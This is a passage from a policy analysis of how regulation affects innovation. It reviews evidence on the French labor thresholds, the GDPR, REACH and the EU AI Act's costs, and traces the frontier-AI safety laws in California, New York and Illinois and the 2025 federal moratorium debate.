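Economists call the second method difference-in-differences. Suppose the EU and the United States each see 100 venture deals a month. After a new European law, the EU has 90 and the United States has 110. The EU fell by 10 while the United States rose by 10, so the estimated effect of the law is 20 fewer EU deals a month.

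That estimate is correct if a worldwide boom would otherwise have given Europe 110 deals as well. But if investors moved ten deals from Europe to the United States, the worldwide total did not change, and the method counted Europe's loss of ten deals twice. Such an estimate can therefore support the competitiveness frame but provide little evidence about the innovation-penalty frame.

### French firms just below 50 employees

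A French company that reaches 50 employees takes on many new duties, such as forming a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll and setting up a health and safety committee. An unusually large number of French companies stay just below this threshold. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, used the threshold to measure how the rules affect patenting.

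The economists found that the share of companies filing patents dropped among those with just under 50 employees. Those companies might have differed from others in some unrelated way, so the economists also looked at how companies responded when their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Companies usually patented more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold.

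To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues used a model in which the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits. In the model, total innovation falls by 5.7 percent. Most of the loss comes from larger companies, which have less reason to grow because they keep paying the tax. The fall in innovation lowers annual economic growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent, which would leave the economy about 3 percent smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise be.

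The rules seem to have discouraged only minor inventions. They had no detectable effect on the 10 percent of patents that later inventors cited most, perhaps because a major invention is worth the cost of crossing the threshold. Allowing for this reduces the estimated loss to 5.3 percent. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the benefits of the rules, such as more say for employees. It also concerns labor law, so the 5.7 percent is not an estimate of the loss from a law on AI or chemicals.

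### The GDPR, apps and venture capital

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent.

The apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them probably did little harm. The missing new apps may matter more. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Success seems to have been hard to predict, because otherwise a costly rule would mostly have discouraged the bad apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the value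 they get from apps.

The main weakness of the study by Janßen and colleagues is that it has no comparison group. The GDPR covers foreign developers too, so hardly any apps were unaffected. They point out that the number of new apps also fell in Apple's store, so a change specific to Google is an unlikely cause. However, both companies tightened their rules against low-quality apps, Apple in 2017 and Google in 2018. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers suggest that the law had an effect, but not necessarily one as large as a third of the market.

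Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European start-ups raised less money and closed fewer deals relative to American ones. The economist Garrett Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, puts the fall in deals at 26 percent. The fall was steepest for new companies and for those that dealt in data or sold to consumers. A general European slump would not obviously have hit those companies hardest, so this pattern makes the GDPR a more likely cause.

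Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, separated the investors by location. Deals led by Americans fell by about 21 percent relative to deals in the United States. Deals led by Europeans fell by about 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by a European investor, which would fit if distance made the new legal risks harder to judge. Data Catalyst, a think tank on the digital economy, supported two of the four researchers.

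These results are consistent with an outflow of American money, so the double-counting problem applies. Johnson adds that the GDPR took effect across nearly all of Europe at once, so any other shock to Europe after May 2018 would look like an effect of the law.

German business surveys show a milder effect. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation*, found that companies shifted from products new to the market toward improvements of existing ones. The shift was small, with sales from market novelties falling by 0.9 percent and sales from smaller improvements rising by 1.8 percent. Total innovation did not fall, at least up to 2020. The GDPR changed the kind of innovation in the opposite direction from the French labor rules, which discouraged small inventions and spared large ones.

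Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reviewed this research expecting to find modest effects at most. They concluded that the GDPR was, on balance, significantly harming innovation in Europe, although they considered several widely discussed papers seriously flawed. They were worried partly by surveys from Bitkom, a German digital industry association. In 2019, 14 percent of companies said the GDPR had stopped an innovation project or kept them from trying one. In every survey since 2020, more than half have said so. Changes in who answered or how they understood the question may explain part of this jump, and the surveys do not measure how valuable the abandoned projects were.

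The GDPR also seems to have helped large companies relative to small ones. Johnson's review found that it harmed smaller firms more and made the market for website data services more concentrated. This fits the capture frame's account of a rule's effects, but not its account of who wanted the rule, since large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the law.

### REACH against its forecasts

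Some forecasts of what REACH would cost were too low and others too high. The Commission had expected direct costs of €2.3 billion over 11 years. Its consultants later estimated that companies had spent about €2.1 billion to meet the first registration deadline, in 2010, with two more to come. That sum was still only about 0.1 percent of the industry's sales over the period.

The industry's consultants had forecast that Germany would lose between 150,000 and 2.35 million jobs. Employment there instead rose from about 39 million in 2005 to about 45 million in 2019. This makes the larger forecasts very hard to believe, since a loss of two million jobs would probably have been visible in the total. But the economy grew for other reasons, so REACH may still have eliminated some jobs, and the forecasts were for an earlier, stricter plan.

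Overestimates of a rule's cost seem to be more common than underestimates. In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with results for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of about half and underestimated only a few. Sometimes companies found cheaper ways to comply than expected, and sometimes fewer companies complied, which reduces a rule's benefits as well as its cost.

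### Rules that prompt inventions

In the 1990s the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to find improvements they had overlooked. In the weak version of this Porter hypothesis, rules stimulate some innovation. In the strong version, the gains can exceed the cost of complying, so regulated companies end up more competitive.

The evidence favors the weak version. In 2011 Paul Lanoie and colleagues published a study of about 4,200 manufacturing facilities in seven industrial countries. Facilities under stricter environmental policy did more environmental research, but the gains from that research did not cover the full cost of the rules. A 2016 study by Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found that the EU's carbon market increased low-carbon patenting among the companies it covered by about 10 percent, with no sign that other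 patenting fell.

The GDPR created a new privacy software industry. Johnson cites a count of 368 vendors in 2023, almost eight times as many as in 2017. Martin and von Grafenstein note that many of these companies started in America, so much of the benefit went outside Europe, which bore the cost of the rule. They also doubt that Blind and colleagues found a Porter effect, because companies may have altered existing products only to comply with the law, and surveys would count those products as innovations even if customers saw no improvement.

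### Harms avoided and the direction of innovation

Most of these studies measure costs. The app study calculated the value consumers got from using apps but left out the value of better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, although part of that change continued an earlier trend.

Benefits are harder to price. Johnson describes a survey of Polish university students who, on average, valued four of the GDPR's rights at €6.50 a month in total, or €78 a year. Students' answers to a hypothetical question are a weak basis for judging a law that covers hundreds of millions of people, but using them is better than assuming the benefit is zero. The Commission suggested that the health benefits of REACH could reach €50 billion over 30 years, but that figure rested on an assumption about how much disease the law would prevent.

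Studies sometimes count a law's intended effect as a loss. Research on Microsoft's cloud service, which Johnson reviews, found that by the GDPR's second year the amount of data European companies stored had fallen by 26 percent relative to the amount American companies stored. An economist studying data-driven products would call that a lost input, but the law's supporters wanted companies to store less data.

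Counting patents or start-ups also treats all innovation as equally desirable. A rule that moves research from addictive apps to privacy tools, or from a toxic chemical to a safer one, could leave the count unchanged or reduce it slightly while making people better off. A rule could also shift research in ways that leave people worse off. Aghion and colleagues found that companies near the French threshold turned toward labor-saving inventions, which lawmakers presumably did not intend.

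The studies may also leave out some costs. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that early rules for a specific technology lock in its first designs, protect established companies and go out of date because agencies are slow to revise them. If this is right, the worst effects would appear decades after a study has ended. Dickinson would instead rely on general law, such as fraud and negligence law, which courts can apply to any technology. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, which is what the precaution frame objects to.

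### The dispute over the AI Act's cost

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Three months later, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes strict technology rules, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. It also estimated that a small company with €10 million in revenue that used a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40 percent of its profit.

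The Center had taken its figures from a study for the Commission by researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consulting firms. The study had found that the Act's requirements could add up to about 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system. In September, three CEPS researchers, some of whom had co-written the study, replied that the Center had misused its figures. They objected that most AI systems would not be high-risk, and that the 17 percent figure was for a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

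The difference is easy to see for every €100 that companies spend on AI:

| Assumption | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| All AI is high-risk and companies start from nothing | €17.00 |
| 10 percent is high-risk, as the study assumed, and companies start from nothing | €1.70 |
| 10 percent is high-risk and companies already do half of the work | €0.85 |

The €400,000 figure was also an extreme case. Most of it was the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the study estimated at €193,000 to €330,000. Many makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, already have one, and a company needs only one for all its AI products. The 40 percent fall in profit corresponds to a company that earns €1 million a year and pays the whole sum at once.

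The study's main point was right, but its assumption that 10 percent of systems would be high-risk was uncertain. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI examined 106 AI systems that companies were using. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and could not classify another 40 percent. If all the unclear systems were high-risk, the extra cost in the example would be almost €10 per €100. Uncertainty about the law's scope adds to the cost, because a company that cannot tell whether a rule applies may have to pay a lawyer or drop the project. The 2021 figures also came before lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

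A more recent estimate from California depended just as heavily on the scope of the rules. When the state's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions, such as those about hiring, in 2025, it lowered its estimate of businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. It expected that about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

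### Fixed costs and revenue thresholds

Start-ups' complaints about compliance are strongest when costs do not depend on a company's size, for example if a law required safety tests, a written plan and a compliance officer that together cost every company $2 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
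| $5 billion | 0.04% |

The $10 million company might have to close. A law that applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue would cost it nothing directly, and would cost covered companies at most 0.4 percent of their revenue. Opponents who say such a law will crush start-ups have to explain how it would harm companies it doesn't cover.

There are several possible explanations. A start-up may buy access to a larger company's model and pay part of the cost through higher prices. Investors may value it less if they expect it to grow into the rule. The French study suggests that companies may also avoid crossing the threshold. In this example, though, crossing it costs an already large company 0.4 percent of revenue, so few would give up much growth to avoid it. Companies would have more reason to do so if the threshold were $5 million, or if the rule carried unlimited liability,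 which cannot be written as a fixed cost.

### Whether China regulates less

The race version of the competitiveness frame assumes that China's companies face fewer rules than American ones. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* (2023) gives several reasons to doubt this. In 2021 a government campaign against Chinese technology companies cut their market value by about $1 trillion. A 2022 regulation required companies to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms, and draft rules on generative AI would have made companies liable for what their systems produced.

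The Chinese government softened its generative AI rules before they took effect in August 2023, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. In 2025 the national legislature left a general AI law out of its annual plan, although the cabinet had listed one in the two previous years. Companies still need to pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public, which no American federal law requires. But the review mostly concerns what the chatbot will say, especially about politics, so it restricts products more than research.

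China therefore does not regulate AI less in general. It may still burden the training of powerful models less than a particular American bill would, which is the relevant comparison when judging that bill. Rivals also sometimes adopt similar rules. Dozens of countries, including China, have passed privacy laws since the EU adopted the GDPR, which reduces any advantage they might have gained from the GDPR's cost.

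### Whether China is racing toward the same goal

Many Americans who speak of an AI race mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) argues that Beijing has a different aim. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Transformer's main funder also supports work on the dangers of AI, but anyone can check these points against public documents.

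However, Transformer reports that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. It also notes that these companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But spending is an imperfect measure of the threat. In 2023 Navigating AI Risks called China's best alternative to ChatGPT "simply subpar" and expected export controls on chips to keep China behind. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that made many Americans think the race was close, and China's best models are now only months behind the leading American ones. A company can catch up even if its government hasn't made AGI a goal, and the government can change its plans once it sees what the company has built.

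David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has said that winning the AI race means the world "runs on the American technology stack", which makes it a contest over adoption. China's stated aim is also adoption, so the two countries may well be competing for the same thing. A race for adoption gives little reason to reject safety tests for a few of the most powerful models, because its outcome depends more on prices, exports and how many businesses use AI.

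Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They worry that an American attempt to win such a race could provoke China into joining it, and both countries would then cut corners on safety. Someone who thinks China will race regardless of what the United States does can reject that argument. It would then matter whether the American lead is longer than the delay a given safety rule causes.

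## State AI safety laws after California's vetoed bill

California has debated AI safety legislation in almost the same terms twice. On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to keep frontier models from causing catastrophes. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which had the same purpose and the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Democrats controlled the legislature by wide margins both times. The different outcomes are not good evidence that framing changes laws, because any weakening of the argument about lost innovation coincided with changes in the bill's text and in the positions of several people who had fought over it.

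### What the two bills required

SB 1047 concerned harms such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing more than $500 million in damage. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes its final terms, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes most of SB 53's. Both bills identified the most powerful models partly by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

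| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that spend over $100 million on computing to train a model, or over $10 million to adapt one | Those that train a model above the threshold, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and write and follow a safety plan | Publish a safety plan and follow it, and publish a report with each new model |
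| Emergency shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

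Companies can still face lawsuits under SB 53. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out that ordinary negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to harm others. SB 1047 would have clarified what that care involved and let the state sue when a disaster was imminent. Without it, courts mostly decide whether a developer took reasonable care after the harm has occurred.

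In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the vetoed bill's safeguards as mostly a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. This understates SB 1047's requirements, which included a shutdown rule and audits, but it describes SB 53 well.

### Who used which frame in 2024

Investors led the campaign against SB 1047, mainly by framing it as a penalty on innovation. More than a hundred founders signed a letter from Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also fought the bill. Researchers at Caltech and the University of California signed open letters because they worried about academic work and open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify.

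Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was the campaign's best-known academic voice. Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would hurt young developers, universities and open-source AI. Li had founded a start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Ten days later Representative Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Pelosi wanted small entrepreneurs and academics to lead the field instead of big technology companies, which is close to the capture frame.

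Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and argued that Congress should write such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments in July, got many of them, and told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign it. The capture frame fits this poorly because most of the largest firms tried to stop the bill.

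Supporters answered with the precaution frame. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, said the danger was serious enough to act on. Anthropic predicted that serious misuse might be one to three years away. Kohler and Klaus report that supporters also said the bill would require developers to keep promises most of them had already made. Wiener told Pelosi that innovation did not depend on leaving safety to technology companies and their investors. He answered the warning that companies would leave by saying that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, so a company would gain nothing by moving its offices.

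### Claims about the text

Some of the opposition rested on mistakes about what SB 1047 required. Brookings examined four widely repeated claims, shortly before Newsom's deadline.

| Claim | What the bill provided | What the sponsors did |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than full certainty | Substituted "reasonable care", a standard with a long history in the courts |
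| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Penalties for perjury, which requires knowingly stating something false | Replaced perjury with civil liability for lying |
| The shutdown rule would kill open-source AI | Wording that left it unclear whether the rule reached models outside a developer's control | Limited the rule to models the developer controls |
| The bill would burden start-ups and academics | Duties only for developers who used very large amounts of computing | Added a price test, so that cheaper computing would not bring in small firms |

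Brookings called the open-source claim ambiguous and the others misrepresentations. It thought the claim about certainty probably helped remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill, and that the standard that replaced it was clearer but probably less strict.

Claims like these change what people believe about the bill's effects rather than reweighting considerations, in Chong and Druckman's terms. Someone who believes that an honest mistake could send a programmer to prison is wrong about those effects, and a correction should change that person's mind. Wiener tried to correct the claim, writing that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." The sponsors then removed the perjury clause anyway. Pelosi announced her opposition the day after the main package of amendments, so changing the text did not win over everyone who objected to it.

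### Newsom's stated reasons

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom asked whether the law should single out models by cost and computing power or by the risks of how people use them. SB 1047 used cost and computing power, so it would have covered a large model doing something trivial and missed a small one doing something dangerous. Newsom thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not rely mainly on the innovation-penalty frame.

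Read literally, this objection is that the bill was too narrow. A law that addressed it would have to cover smaller models used in hospitals, banks or power stations, and the start-ups that campaigned for a veto would have liked that even less.

In his veto letter, Newsom also accepted much of the precaution frame, agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He rejected the argument that California should leave AI regulation to the federal government, and said a California-only law might well be warranted. He did not mention China, start-ups, open-source models or liability.

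Newsom opened his veto letter by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He wrote that regulating only the largest models might come at the expense of "the very innovation that fuels advancement", and ended by warning against needlessly thwarting the technology's promise. Twelve days before the veto, at a conference hosted by the software company Salesforce, he had said more directly that the bill could have a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers.

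After the veto, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". Economic Security California Action (2024), one of the bill's co-sponsors, said the veto ignored strong public support for holding big technology companies accountable. On the same day, it and the other two co-sponsors issued a release calling the veto a "setback for responsible AI development". The opponents used a single theme and the sponsors used at least two. Junk and Rasmussen's research suggests this difference could matter, though two press releases are thin evidence of it.

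### What had changed by 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier models. Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047, led the group with the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Their report, published in June 2025, made the case for a milder law, favoring public disclosure, whistleblower protection, a system for reporting incidents and outside risk assessment.

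Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a small bill about whistleblowers and public computing for researchers. In July, after the report came out, he added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. That draft also required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote.

Industry opposition to SB 53 was weaker than it had been to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI and Meta did not campaign against it as they had against the earlier one, although trade associations still objected. The companies had less to object to by then. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says that SB 53 became law after significant changes that powerful AI developers had asked for.

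When Newsom signed SB 53, he said that California could protect its communities and still let its AI industry thrive. Supporters of SB 1047 had made the same "no trade-off" argument without success.

The change from a liability frame to a transparency frame may not be what got SB 53 signed, because Wiener had also changed the remedy. Newsom could have given innovation the same weight in both years and still vetoed the more burdensome bill and signed the lighter one. The models had also become more capable, and Congress had come close to blocking state AI laws that summer, which gave California's leaders a reason to act while they could. Showing that the frame alone made the difference would require a case in which Newsom received the text of SB 53 with the arguments of 2024, or the 2024 bill with the arguments for SB 53.

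Newsom's main complaint in the veto letter was that the bill selected models by the size of their training run and ignored how people use them. SB 53 does the same, so it does not cover a dangerous model just under the threshold. If this objection had been decisive, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 too. His decision to sign it is partly defensible, because a crude threshold does less harm when crossing it mostly means publishing documents. He had also asked for a law based on evidence, and the experts' report supplied some. Still, the two decisions suggest that the cost of the rules mattered more than the veto letter implied.

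If so, the innovation argument probably influenced the contents of SB 53 more than whether California passed a law at all. The record does not show how much of that influence came from the argument itself and how much came from the lobbying power of the companies that made it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, used the precaution frame when he asked whether people would let their child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags (Gounardes, 2025).

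Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide on the RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it the next year, as New York governors can do, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

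| | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Largest fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |
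| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

Hochul's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That can explain why she wanted to drop the ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk", since a company might not know what counts as unreasonable. But it doesn't explain the smaller fines, because a maximum fine of $3 million is no more specific than one of $30 million. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the largest fine fell from about 6 percent of a year's revenue to 0.6 percent.

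The sponsors won some things back. Route Fifty reports that Hochul first proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, as in California, but the final law gives them 72 hours. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe how they approach those risks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, which California's law does not let its agency do. Assembly Member Alex Bores, the other sponsor, said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling".

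The switch from training costs to revenue most clearly addressed worries about start-ups, because a young company can no longer fall under the main duties just by spending its investors' money. But the change had a drawback under the competitiveness frame, because many AI developers raise millions or billions of dollars while earning little, and Route Fifty notes that Chinese companies tend to have lower revenue. An American company with $600 million in revenue would have to publish a safety plan in New York, while a Chinese rival with $300 million would not, even if their models were equally powerful. Large Chinese conglomerates would not avoid the requirement this way, since the law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

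### Illinois and the audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement New York had dropped. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

The audit drew the most criticism. The technology trade association NetChoice told a House committee that there was no profession of AI safety auditors and no accepted standards for them to apply. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, then used this to argue that compliance would hurt innovation, because every dollar a company spends on it is one it does not spend on research. Bos also predicted that investors would value companies in Illinois less,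 talent would go elsewhere, and start-ups would suffer most.

The concern about missing auditors had merit, and the amendments addressed it. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) describes a hearing at which John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Changes requested by Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and the nonprofit Secure AI followed within days. The enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have experience with specialists in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. To protect trade secrets, a company can make auditors read documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes or copies. The sponsors also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill did not create new civil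 liability.

The claim about start-ups was much weaker. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, but only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to hire an auditor. Kudon also said that small companies adapting larger models could fall under the law's definition of a frontier developer. This is possible because the law counts later modifications toward a model's total training. Such a company would have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but would not need an audit or a safety plan.

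Bos also objected to a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and to the phrase "child safety risk". Neither appears in the enacted law's definitions or its list of developers' duties, so Bos may have been working from an earlier draft. The warning that developers would leave Illinois has the same problem Wiener had pointed out in California, because the law applies to any large developer that offers a frontier model in the state, wherever its laboratory is.

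Kudon's better argument used the patchwork frame, saying that companies had expected three states to adopt the same rules and Illinois was adding a new one. OpenAI had used the same frame but drawn a different conclusion. It still preferred a federal law, but its representative told senators that aligned state laws could set a national direction, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Illinois also gave companies a way to avoid the patchwork by letting them comply through an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists, provided that it includes independent audits. Congress could still override the state law.

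Critics of SB 1047 had raised much the same objection to outside audits in 2024, saying the audits would base liability on best practices that did not yet exist. SB 1047 was vetoed, New York removed its audit, and Illinois kept one after delaying it and defining the auditors. The objection barely changed, so something else must explain much of the difference. The Illinois bill had the support of two leading developers and a governor who did not demand that lawmakers start again from California's text. The danger also looked less hypothetical by then. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, on an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and notes that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public as too powerful a cyberweapon.

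*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good or the model is safe. A company with a vague plan could pass easily.

JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes a description of Illinois as a leader in "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth". The innovation frame therefore accompanied both the signing of this law and the veto in California. The word "safety" was also applied to bills with different aims. In February 2026 an Illinois senator had introduced a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety plan and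 a transparency report.

### When AI bills divide the parties

The near-unanimous votes in Illinois raise the question of when legislators treat AI as a party issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (January 2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied the years before states began to legislate on frontier models. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, as a follow-up to the email experiment on AI webinars, and examined four laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

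In the survey, 73 percent of respondents, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The rest chose the other answer, that AI's benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. Sixty-five percent of respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. Republicans were somewhat more likely to say that regulation would stifle innovation, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

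The parties disagreed about the remedy. Formal government regulation had the support of 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Republicans also gave much more weight to private companies' views. If this is typical, arguments about innovation aimed at Republicans should work better against a bill's enforcement provisions than against the idea that AI is risky.

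Only about 2 percent of the invited legislators answered the survey. None were from California, and Republicans were overrepresented. Those who answered are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

The cases show how sponsors kept bills out of party fights. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsored a bill requiring makers of software that assesses defendants before trial to show that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was a racial problem, so the sponsor began to talk about transparency and dropped the requirement. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. A trade group for bail companies, whose business the software threatened, had helped to write the bill. As with SB 53, the framing and the text changed together, so it is unclear from the vote which change won over the opponents.

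In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews. But a small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on party lines, while its 2022 law restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes, including from some who had opposed the insurance bill. Six academics had testified for the facial recognition bill, which covered schools as well as the police.

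Jacobson and colleagues call this last technique subsystem shopping, in which sponsors attach a new issue to whichever established policy area is most favorable to it. It resembles the search for a sympathetic venue that Baumgartner and Jones described, except that the sponsor chooses a subject instead of an institution. The frontier laws may have benefited from something similar, since catastrophic risk fits emergency planning more naturally than civil rights, and Illinois gave the job to its emergency management agency.

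The study covers only bills that passed, so it cannot show how often party conflict stopped a bill. It predicts that agreement between the parties will fade as legislators move from disclosure to stricter rules and as AI companies coordinate their lobbying more. All five senators who voted against Illinois's bill in 2026 were Republicans, but most of their Republican colleagues voted for it, including its audit requirement.

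## Congress and the White House on AI, 2025 to 2026

While California, New York and Illinois were writing these laws, the main federal fight over AI in 2025 was about whether to stop state regulation, and the race and patchwork frames shaped that debate. By the end of 2026, members of both parties were proposing ways for the federal government to stop dangerous models. Congress has still passed no law on frontier models, so any effect the frames had on federal policy shows up only in deleted clauses, executive orders and drafts.

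### The moratorium of 2025

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing almost all laws aimed specifically at AI, without creating federal rules to replace them.

Supporters said that differing state rules would slow American companies while China caught up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI telling the White House in March 2025 that a "patchwork" of state rules "risks bogging down innovation". Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

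Republican senators planned to pass the budget bill under rules that require only a simple majority but exclude provisions with no real effect on the budget. Cruz's committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, so states would have to refrain from regulating AI to get the money.

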